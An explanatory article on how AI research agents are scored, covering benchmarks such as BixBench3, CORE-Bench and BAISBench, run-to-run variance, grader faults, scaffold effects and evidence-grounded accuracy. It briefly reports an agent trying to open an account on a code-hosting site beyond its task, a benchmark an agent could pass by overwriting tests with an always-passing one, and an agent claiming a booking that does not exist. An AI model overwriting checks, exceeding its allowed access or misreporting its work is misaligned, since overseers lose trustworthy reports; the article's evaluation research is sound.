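# Scoring AI research agents: fixed-answer benchmarks and the problem of open-ended research

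## Research tasks, benchmarks and what a score is meant to show

An AI research agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works on a research task by repeatedly taking an action, such as running code, and reading the result before acting again. Developers have built such agents for biology, materials science, machine learning and other fields. To compare them, evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scoring is easiest when every task has one correct answer, because a program can then mark thousands of attempts consistently and with little effort. Much research has no such answer, so evaluators have had to find other ways to score it.

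The question matters for AI safety mainly because some of the research agents do is on AI itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on agents automating this work, and judges the evidence on whether they can do it to be thin. AI companies also track AI research ability in their safety frameworks, which tie stronger safeguards to stated levels of capability. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, set a threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* placed all three models in that family below High for AI self-improvement. Such frameworks have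 also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Underestimating what agents can do may let a model cross a threshold unnoticed, while overestimating it may lead companies to impose safeguards too early.

### One task, from raw data to score

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks built from published biology studies. One of the studies examined how losing the gene *tcer-1* affects the roundworm *C. elegans*. For this task, the agent receives raw RNA sequencing files from normal worms and two mutant strains, with three biological replicates of each. It is also given a research objective and detailed guidance on method, down to which program to use for trimming the sequences and which statistical package to use for comparing the strains. It then has up to 24 hours to produce a set of data tables.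 In a typical stretch of work, the agent might run a command, read an error message, install a missing package and run the command again. Across the benchmark, an average attempt took 695 model turns and 6.8 hours, and cost $43.

The scaffold is the software around the model. It gives the model its instructions and tools, keeps track of what has happened so far and starts each new turn of the loop. In BixBench3 the tools are a command shell, Python, a text editor, and tools for requesting web access and submitting the work. A score always measures a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states, and the scaffold can affect it a great deal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems that developers reported in real projects. It solved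 63.5% of them with one scaffold and 34.9% with another.

A grader is whatever turns the agent's output into a score: a program, a person or another AI model. The main grader in BixBench3 is a program. It opens each table that the agent produced and lines it up with the table that the original researchers published. For a table of measurements it then multiplies three numbers:

score = F1 (rows) × F1 (columns) × concordance correlation

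The F1 terms drop when the agent's table lacks genes or samples that the published table contains, or has extra ones. The concordance correlation drops when the values disagree, including when they have the right order but the wrong scale. A table passes if the product of the three numbers is 0.80 or above, and the task score is the share of tables that pass. Multiplying makes the test fairly strict. A table with 0.93 on all three numbers just passes, at 0.804, while one with 0.92 on all three fails, at 0.779.

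Each run also leaves a trace, a full record of the agent's actions, the results it read and its written reasoning. The program that scores the tables does not use the trace. Koch and colleagues gave a shortened version of each trace to a language model, which labelled how the run had gone wrong, such as by stopping early or repeatedly retrying a failing command. Graders can look at the trace, the final result or both, and the two can differ. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

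### What "deterministic" can describe

Evaluators often call this kind of benchmark deterministic. The word can describe the answer, the grader or the agent's run, and these uses are easy to confuse.

A task's answer is deterministic when someone has fixed it in advance. Reproducing the published worm tables is a fixed-answer task because the tables serve as the answer key. A grader is deterministic when it always gives the same work the same mark. Programs that compare files normally do this, but language models used as graders often do not, even with an answer key, so a fixed answer does not guarantee a repeatable mark.

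A repeatable score also doesn't require a fixed answer. A proof checker verifies each step of a proposed mathematical proof, and it works just as well on a theorem that nobody has proved before. The tests in SWE-bench Verified run the repaired software and accept any repair that passes, including one its developers hadn't thought of. Evaluators can also time a program without knowing the fastest possible time. Open problems can therefore have deterministic graders if somebody can specify in advance what counts as success.

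An agent's run is almost never deterministic. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two settings of the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. They ran every combination ten times on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. Although the software tests stayed the same, the share of tasks solved varied between runs of the benchmark by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One model still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% at temperature zero, which should in theory remove the chance element. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they split up and batch the calculations, and this can be enough to change a word. The agent then takes a slightly different action, reads a different result and may end up trying another solution. Runs often split within the first few percent of their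 length. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists further sources of variation outside the model, such as tool errors, timeouts and ambiguous task descriptions.

Because of this, evaluators who can afford repeated runs often report two further figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates are

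pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The figures can lie very far apart. For a task solved in 5 of 10 runs, pass@5 is 99.6% and pass^5 is 0.4%. Over the whole of SWE-bench Verified, the model DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. A scientist who can quickly recognise a good result may care most about the 52.9%. Someone who has to trust a single run should look at the other two.

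BixBench3 reports 260 completed runs of 13 models on 20 tasks, or one run per model on each task. The four best models scored 0.48, 0.47, 0.46 and 0.46. Given how much scores varied on a benchmark 25 times as large, the order of these four is not reliable evidence of which model is better.

### Which steps of research leave something to check

In simplified form, research is a loop in which a researcher picks a question, forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment to test it, interprets the result and then revises the hypothesis or the plan. Real projects often take these steps out of order, but listing them makes it easier to see which ones a program can grade.

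The experiment is the easiest part of research to score because it leaves code, data and tables, and a program can rerun the code or compare the tables with others. An interpretation leaves a written claim. If an earlier study drew a conclusion from the same data, a grader can compare the two. Otherwise, someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Later data may show that a hypothesis was false, but it may still have been well worth testing, and some true hypotheses are trivial. The choice of question is even harder to score because questions are not correct or incorrect. Revision may leave no trace in the finished work, so a grader who wants to know why an agent dropped one idea for another usually has to read the record of the run.

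Many evaluations of AI research agents give the agent a fixed number to improve, such as a model's accuracy after training. Kirgis and colleagues grant that this makes scoring objective, repeatable and inexpensive. But they object that improving a number is not a way to choose a set of hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or see that an approach has failed and the agent should start again.

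BixBench3's task descriptions prescribe both the analyses and the methods, because an agent free to choose its own method might pick a scientifically sound one and still get a low score if its tables differed from the published ones. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a good score therefore shows that an agent can carry out a specified analysis, but not whether it can tell which analyses are worth doing.

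Older terms for this difference are "well-structured" and "ill-structured" problems. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973) listed six traits of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The next three are that the solver can represent every state it might reach or consider, every move between states, and all the knowledge it might acquire. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the real world, the representation accurately predicts the effects of those actions. Sixth, all of this takes only a practical amount of computation. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these traits. Simon's main example is an architect designing a house, who starts with no definite test of a good design and no complete list of the shapes and materials to consider.

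Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and argued that hardly any problem is well structured until someone has prepared it for a solver. Even proving a theorem falls short, because a proof checker supplies a mechanical test but the mathematician may need an idea from outside the formal language in which the problem was posed. Work can therefore be easy to mark and still require considerable invention. Simon observed that an architect breaks a job into pieces, such as choosing a heating system, each of which is fairly well structured while the architect is working on it. The whole is "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". The worm study looks much the same, since counting RNA molecules with a named program is a well-structured problem, but someone first had to decide that those molecules were worth counting. In BixBench3,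 the original biologists and the benchmark's designers had made that decision before the agent started.

Simon wanted to show that AI would need no fundamentally new methods to handle ill-structured problems. The difficulty of scoring work on such problems does not contradict this, since an agent might be good at open-ended work well before anyone has a good way to measure it.

David Jonassen, who studied how to teach problem solving, drew the distinction more sharply in 1997. He described well-structured problems as having convergent solutions that a limited set of rules can reach, and ill-structured problems as having several possible solutions, with uncertainty about which concepts apply and which solution is best. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) based the benchmark *DeepResearch Arena* on this theory. They used AI models to turn recordings of more than 200 academic seminars into over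 10,000 open-ended tasks, such as identifying gaps in a literature or designing a study. Because the open-ended reasoning had no reference answers, one language model wrote a checklist for each task and another marked the agent's response against it. These tasks are closer to the early steps of the research loop than those of BixBench3, but the scores depend on the judgement of the models that write and apply the checklists.

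### Reliability and construct validity

Two properties of a score help in thinking about this trade-off. Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring of the same work gives the same result. Construct validity is how well the score measures the ability people say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable. An accurate scale is also reliable, but its reading is not a valid measure of height.

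BixBench3 has an example of a reliable score with doubtful validity. On one task, Claude Opus 5 used its own column names instead of the specified ones, such as "Col-0" in place of a longer label. The scoring program treated the columns as missing. It would do so every time, so the score is reliable, but a wrong column name is weak evidence of whether the model can analyse biological data. Formatting errors of this kind on three tasks helped lower the model's score to 0.41, which put it seventh. When Koch and colleagues excluded those three tasks for every model, Claude Opus 5 came second with 0.455, just behind GPT 5.6 Sol with 0.458.

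The lower score is defensible, because most of the other models followed the format and a scientist who delegates an analysis may well need the files in a particular form. A score of 0.41 is reasonable as a measure of how well an agent carries out delegated work, but too low as a measure of its skill in biology. The score's validity therefore depends on what it is used to claim.

To check whether the program's scores were valid, Koch and colleagues asked biologists to rate 25 of the agents' tables from 1 to 5 by how well they preserved the biological meaning of the published ones. The ratings rose with the scores (rank correlation 0.76), which is decent evidence that the scores reflect more than formatting. However, all 25 tables came from a single model. The pass mark of 0.80 was the average score of the tables that the biologists rated 4 or 5, so unless those tables all scored the same,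 some that the biologists rated highly must have failed.

Another approach is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an ability such as mathematical reasoning as a construct, something that nobody can measure directly. If several benchmarks all measure it, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. The scores should also be distinguishable from scores for different abilities (discriminant validity), since otherwise the benchmarks may all be measuring a general skill, such as following instructions. For research agents, this would mean checking whether those that reproduce analyses well also choose good hypotheses, which requires a trustworthy way of scoring hypotheses.

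All this assumes that a benchmark's designers have said what they want to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, and the reviewers classed 48% of those definitions as contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Exact matching against a stored answer was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81% of the papers. Just 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

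These figures are somewhat rough. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The review also covers language models in general and stops in 2024, before most benchmarks for research agents appeared. But "research ability" is at least as hard to define as the "reasoning" that many of the reviewed benchmarks try to test, and it includes several steps, some of which an agent may do much better than others. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers measure such components separately and state which they left out.

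## How an answer key produces a consistent score

An answer key works well for tasks that involve reproducing a published result, because the answer is already known. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on such tasks, using 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science that have shared data and code. An agent has to get the code running and then answer questions about its output, such as how accurate a trained model is or what the correlation is between two measurements in a plot of kitchen air quality. Most benchmarks with answer keys turn a task into a score in much the same way.

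### From a folder of code to a mark

Each task gives the agent a folder of code and data and a prompt with one to eight questions. The 90 papers have 181 questions in all, and each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. At the Easy level, the folder already contains the output of a successful run, so the agent only has to find the answers in it. At the Medium level, the agent gets a Dockerfile, a file of instructions that a computer can follow to set up the right software automatically. At the Hard level, the agent gets only the authors' README file and must work out for itself what to install and which command to run.

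Because the questions and correct answers are the same at every level, the differences in score show where agents fail. The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4o, solved 60% of Easy tasks, 58% of Medium tasks and 21% of Hard tasks. Hard tasks were therefore harder mostly because the agent had to set up and run the software. But it also failed 40% of Easy tasks, where the results were already in the folder. At that level, it answered 59% of questions about figures correctly, compared with 88% of questions about text.

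The agent works in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can affect. For every task, the evaluation software creates a new virtual machine, copies in the folder and the agent, downloads the results at the end and deletes the machine. Nothing left over from one task can affect the next, and the agent can't tamper with the grader, which runs on a different machine. Hundreds of tasks can run at once, which cut the time for a full evaluation from over 20 days to a little over two hours. Agents could still use the web, however, and one tried to open an account on CodeOcean, the website that hosted the papers' code, to look up missing software requirements. It failed only because the site needed JavaScript. Siegel and colleagues blocked the site in the version they released.

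The agent finishes by writing a file called report.json that pairs each question with an answer. The grader reads only this file and finds each answer by the wording of its question, so an agent can do all the work correctly and still fail by leaving out the file or altering a question. The original grader would fail an agent for dropping a full stop, so Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a later version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, ignores punctuation at the end of a question or answer.

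The grader then compares each answer with the key. Text, such as an axis label, has to match, and a number has to fall within a set tolerance. A task passes only if every answer is right. Under this rule, an agent that gets each question right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass an eight-question task only 43% of the time. The rule also makes lucky passes unlikely, because every task includes at least one question whose answer is hard to guess. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also uses hard-to-guess answers for this reason.

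An agent gets no credit for partial progress. On one Easy task, the GPT-4o agent had to report a p-value from a particular figure. It opened two other figures, answered "> 0.05", and scored zero, the same as an agent that never opened the folder.

### How close is close enough

Some programs give slightly different results each time, for instance because they train a model from a random starting point. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand and used the results to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. They took the method from Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, who wanted a way to tell whether a repeat of a psychology study agreed with the original. For an original study with N₁ observations and a repeat with N₂, the interval for the new mean is

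mean ± t × s × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)

where s is the standard deviation in the original study and t depends on N₁. With three manual runs and one run by the agent, this becomes

mean ± 4.303 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

The 1 under the square root allows for random variation in the agent's own run, and the 1/3 allows for error in an average of only three runs. The multiplier of 4.303 is much larger than the familiar 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of how much the results vary. Suppose the manual runs give 0.709, 0.712 and 0.715. The mean is 0.712 and s is 0.003, so the grader accepts any result from about 0.697 to 0.727.

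A 95% confidence interval, which people often confuse with a prediction interval, would be the wrong tool here because it estimates where the long-run average lies. In this example, it would run only from 0.705 to 0.719. If the results follow a normal distribution, a grader that used it would reject about one in six correct reruns.

Only 17 of CORE-Bench's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, and the prediction interval gave those a generous tolerance. For the rest, the three manual runs agreed exactly, so s was zero and the interval shrank to a single point. If all three runs printed 0.71234, an agent that reported 0.7123 failed, and so did one whose computer arrived at 0.71235 because it rounded slightly differently. Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024) point out in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* that such intervals account only for sampling error and ignore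 other sources, such as measurement error.

In December 2025, Inspect Evals began rounding the agent's answer to the number of digits in the key. This helps when the agent gives too many digits, but not when it gives too few. A fixed margin, such as 0.1% of the correct value, would handle both cases, though someone would have to choose a suitable margin for each quantity.

Very noisy code creates the opposite problem, because almost any answer would fall within an interval calculated from its runs. Two runs of one program on CodeOcean gave probabilities of 0.42 and 0.78 for the same event, and Siegel and colleagues left the program out.

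### What the average leaves uncertain

The benchmark score is the share of tasks that the agent passes. If an agent passes a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Siegel and colleagues used half of the papers to develop their agent and the other 45 to test it. The GPT-4o agent scored 21% on the Hard level, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 12 points either way. This range reflects how much the score could vary with a different sample of 45 similar papers. The agent's three runs on the same papers gave a much narrower 95% interval, 2.6 points either way, but that covers only the variation between runs. Estimating how the agent would do on new papers requires the wider range.

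The average also doesn't show how consistently the agent solves each task. The GPT-4o agent solved 22.2% of the 45 Hard tasks in a single attempt. Over three attempts, it solved 14 tasks at least once (a pass@3 of 31.1%) but only four all three times (a pass^3 of 8.9%).

If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, pass@3 would have been about 52% and pass^3 about 1%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and failed most tasks nearly every time.

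Models have become far more capable since then, but they are still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. These models succeeded at least once in every family, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Among all the models tested, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

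These numbers probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The questions also need only one reply, while a research agent takes hundreds of steps, which gives it more chances to make a mistake but also to notice and correct one.

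### One model at 42%, 78% and 95%

A comparison of scaffolds revealed the largest known errors in CORE-Bench scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) set out to compare models under standard conditions, because earlier results often came from different scaffolds and test environments. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including CORE-Bench Hard, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000.

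For CORE-Bench they used two scaffolds, a general-purpose one and CORE-Agent, and CORE-Agent did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. Siegel and colleagues had built CORE-Agent for the benchmark in a few days by adding some practical hints to AutoGPT, an existing general agent, along with a check that report.json existed and contained the right questions. With GPT-4o, these changes had raised the score on the Hard level from 6.7% to 21.5%. AutoGPT had therefore scored lower partly because it lacked a reliable way to submit its work.

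In November 2025 the leaderboard team tested Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, and it scored 42%. A few days later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the same model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. The team checked the result and got 78%. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists results for four Claude models with both scaffolds, each from a single run on the 45 test papers:

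| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

If the two runs in each row were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 percentage points. The gain for Opus 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance, but the loss for Opus 4.1 could easily be. The other two gains are suggestive. Opus 4.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, with CORE-Agent but much higher with Claude Code. Giving every model the same scaffold may therefore have put these two in the wrong order, even though it had seemed the fair way to compare them.

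Sayash Kapoor offered two possible explanations for these results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may have helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. Either would mean that no single scaffold is neutral. Evaluators could look for the best scaffold for each model, but the scores would then also depend on how hard they searched. At the least, as Kapoor argues, companies that publish scores should say which scaffold they used.

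The step from 78% to 95% came from correcting the benchmark. Carlini had noticed that the grader was rejecting some good answers. In some cases the manual runs had agreed exactly, so the accepted interval had zero width and the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. In others, the question was ambiguous and the agent had chosen a reasonable reading that differed from the one in the key. The team checked the answers by hand and marked eight tasks as correct. They removed a ninth because its code had to download a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

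The published percentages fit 35 passes out of 45 before these changes and 42 out of 44 afterwards. Seven more tasks passed, so one of the eight regraded tasks may have passed already. Either way, only two of the ten tasks that the agent had apparently failed were real failures, in which it could not resolve problems with the software packages or identify the relevant results.

Nobody noticed these errors for more than a year because a grader can wrongly reject an answer only if the answer is right. When Siegel and colleagues released the benchmark, the best agents solved about 20% of the Hard tasks. Such an agent would have correctly solved perhaps one or two of the eight faulty tasks, and those would have been hidden among more than 35 other failures. By the time Opus 4.5 was solving nearly every task, most of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. Stronger agents also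 found valid methods that the designers hadn't expected. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading was good enough for about the first 80% of the benchmark, but that people needed to check the last 20%.

On December 3, 2025, the team declared CORE-Bench solved. They had planned to introduce a private set of new papers once an agent passed 80%, which Opus 4.5 did only after the regrading. The 95% seems a fair description of what it could do on these tasks, with two reservations. First, apart from the removal of the task with the dead web address, the corrections Kapoor describes were for good answers that the grader had rejected, and looking for errors of that kind can only raise a score. Second, Opus 4.5 is the only model on the leaderboard with a manually corrected score. Comparing its 95% with another model's uncorrected score would exaggerate the difference, so its uncorrected 78% is the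 better figure for comparisons.

### Faulty graders in other benchmarks

Errors of this size are not unusual. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around two conditions. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the grader passes the work if and only if the agent has solved the task. In CORE-Bench, the dead web address broke the first condition and the zero-width intervals broke the second. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

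Some of the faults lower scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section stopped working properly when the websites changed, which made one leading agent's score on that section 28 percentage points too low. Other faults raise scores. KernelBench checks code for graphics processors by running it on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers, not the data's shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of programs that had passed and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

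In their most striking examples, an agent could score well without solving the tasks. In 38% of the tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer service, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the booking database has stayed the same, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent that used GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes.

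These last two figures measure how far an agent could fool the grader. An agent that honestly attempts the tasks would gain less from the same weakness, so subtracting the figures from published scores would overcorrect. The errors in OSWorld and KernelBench, however, distorted the scores of agents that were trying to do the work. At around 30 points, these errors are larger than many of the differences that people use benchmarks to detect.

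Many such faults are easy to find. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the problem in τ-bench immediately. Zhu and colleagues also recommend running an automatic solver that already has the correct solution. If it fails a task, the task must be broken. Repeating the test from time to time would catch dead links and altered websites. They also suggest checking for odd patterns, such as agents failing easy tasks or passing only hard ones. Faults like the one in CORE-Bench are harder to anticipate because they appear only when an agent gives a correct answer in an unexpected form.

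### What the designers cut to make answers checkable

Siegel and colleagues used 90 of the 5,090 projects then hosted on CodeOcean. A project had to be in Python or R, take up less than 10 gigabytes, run in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, and produce clearly labelled results that varied little between runs. It also had to work on the researchers' own computers. The questions covered only selected results from each paper. PaperBench has agents reproduce the main findings of whole papers, and it needs detailed rubrics to grade their work.

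These limits had a good practical reason. Checking whether an ordinary paper can be reproduced may take an expert several hours, so Siegel and colleagues needed a source of papers already known to work. But the limits also removed much of what makes reproduction difficult. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for a clear bias towards projects that were already reproducible. Kapoor accepts that real papers may be harder, because their code can take longer to run and because someone may want to reproduce the whole paper.

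Attempts to reproduce papers outside the benchmark often fail. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine learning papers, and found that only 18 of the 28 papers with shared code and data were fully reproducible. In six cases, the volunteers could not fully reproduce the results even after corresponding with the original authors. Siegel and colleagues saw no need to include papers like these because they were testing whether agents could reproduce the output of the code, not whether the papers were right.

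An agent working on CORE-Bench can therefore assume that the code will run and that a correct answer exists, so it should keep trying if it gets an error. But a researcher checking an unfamiliar paper eventually has to decide whether the fault lies in the attempt or in the paper. REPRO-Bench, a social science benchmark, tests this decision by having agents rate from 1 to 4 how well a paper's main findings can be reproduced. Its tasks still have fixed answers, but each answer is somebody's judgement of the evidence, and rerunning the code is not enough to confirm it.

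## Whether a correct answer came from the evidence

For *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave an agent a data file on gene activity in individual cells from human hamstring tendons. They asked which of four genes identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The answer key listed PECAM1, which they had deleted from the file. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, noted that PECAM1 was "not in the dataset's gene list" but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and it got full marks.

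An agent can reach a correct answer by analysing the data, remembering the answer or ruling out the other options. Scoring against an answer key gives all three the same mark. But a scientist with a new dataset has no published answer to remember and usually no options to rule out, so a score that counts all three may be a poor guide to how well an agent would do with new data.

The tendon question comes from BAISBench, which Luo, Jia and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*. They had GPT-4o pick out conclusions from 41 published single-cell studies and turn them into multiple-choice questions, which a human expert then revised. For each of the 193 questions, an agent gets the study's data and brief background. Five graduate-level bioinformaticians each answered a fifth of the questions, and the best agent scored about as well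 as they did.

### What simpler checks can detect

Luo and colleagues checked whether agents were answering from memory. When they withheld the data, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. They attributed the above-chance accuracy mainly to a change in the prompt, which no longer told agents to derive their answers from the data. They then restored that instruction and paired each question with an unrelated dataset. Accuracy dropped substantially, and the agents often reported that they had too little information. Luo and colleagues concluded that the instruction makes agents rely on the data.

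That conclusion is too strong. An agent might decline to answer when the file is obviously wrong, such as a file of eye cells for a question about tendons, and still rely on memory when the file looks right. Both checks also compare averages, so they can't show which of an agent's correct answers came from the data.

Still, testing a model without the data is a simple way to find questions that are easy to answer from memory. *HeurekaBench* (2026), another biology benchmark, reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 53% of BAISBench's questions without data, but only 35% of HeurekaBench's. HeurekaBench based its questions on findings that had been confirmed by running code on the original data.

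The answer format also affects the score. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) tested one agent in three formats on BixBench, an earlier benchmark related to BixBench3. The agent scored 48.8% when it had to write its own answer, 55.1% on multiple choice with an option to decline, and 64.4% on multiple choice without one. In the format with the option to decline, a second model matched the agent's written answer to the closest option without seeing the analysis. The list of options therefore raised the score after the agent had finished its work, though some of the added marks may have gone to good answers that were marked wrong in the open format.

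### Three edited versions of each dataset

Zhang and Li wanted to know whether an answer would change if the evidence did. For each question, they chose a reference statistic, a calculation that shows which answer the data support. For the tendon question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the gene with the largest difference is the supported answer. They fixed these statistics in advance so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

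They then made three edited versions of each dataset:

- The null version keeps the evidence intact. It shuffles the order of the cells and genes and renames the cells and donors, so the answer should stay the same.
- The withdrawn version removes the evidence needed to decide. For the tendon question, this meant deleting PECAM1.
- The reversed version, or flip, makes a different option correct. Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 now had the pattern expected of an endothelial marker.

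Other questions needed different edits. For a question about which cell type was most common, for example, they could reverse the answer by removing some cells of that type. After each edit, they recalculated the reference statistic on every file to check that the edit had worked.

Zhang and Li also ran every version, including the unedited one, through the same program to remove clues to the edits. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. Some files also contained summaries calculated from the original data.

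They justify the extra work with a short proof. Two agents could take exactly the same steps on the original data and give the same answer, but if someone swapped the two genes, one would change its answer to PAX7 and the other would stay with PECAM1. A grader that sees only the original run has identical information about both agents, so it has to give them the same score, even if it reads the whole trace.

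A trace can still be good evidence of whether an answer came from the data, even though the proof rules out certainty. If an agent never opened the data file, its answer can't have come from the data. The harder case is an agent that runs a sensible analysis but would have given the same answer whatever the analysis showed.

### From 95% accuracy to 41%

To combine these tests into one number, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA. It is the share of runs that meet three conditions:

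EGA = share of runs where (original answer = key) and (withdrawn answer ≠ original answer, or the agent reports that the data cannot decide) and (reversed answer = newly supported option)

Each run on the original data is paired with runs by the same agent on the edited versions. A stricter form of EGA accepts only an explicit report after withdrawal, because an agent might change its answer by guessing.

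On the tendon question, the agents made 16 runs with each version of the data:

| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but reports that the data cannot decide | PAX7 | Analysis |
| 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | Elimination |
| 11 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | Recall |

Ordinary accuracy is 16 out of 16. Only the first three runs meet all the conditions, so EGA is 3/16, or 19%. The two runs in the second row followed the data when it supported another gene. But deleting PECAM1 left the evidence against the other three options in place, so an agent could still reach the key by ruling them out. The names in the last column describe patterns of answers that are consistent with recall or elimination but don't directly show how the model arrived at an answer.

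A single reference statistic could settle only 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions. For four of those, the original data did not support the answer in the key, which left 18 questions from 13 studies. Zhang and Li tested three Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, running each model three times on every version. They also ran Biomni, a scaffold for biomedical research, once with Claude Sonnet 5. None of the agents had web access.

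| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

Together, the three models in Claude Code scored 95% with data and 83% without, and their EGA was 41%. Random variation doesn't explain the drop to 41%, because these agents gave the same answer after a null edit 98% of the time, exactly as often as when they ran twice on the original file.

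Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from changing its answer when evidence was withdrawn without reporting that anything was missing. Under the strict form of EGA, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%. The ranking of the agents is uncertain because 18 questions are too few to measure these rates precisely. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%.

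The questions may also have been unusually easy to answer from memory. Six of them ask for marker genes, which biologists use to identify cell types, and the Claude models answered 96% of these correctly without data. The 41% therefore shows how large the problem can be, but it is not a reliable estimate for the rest of BAISBench or for other fields.

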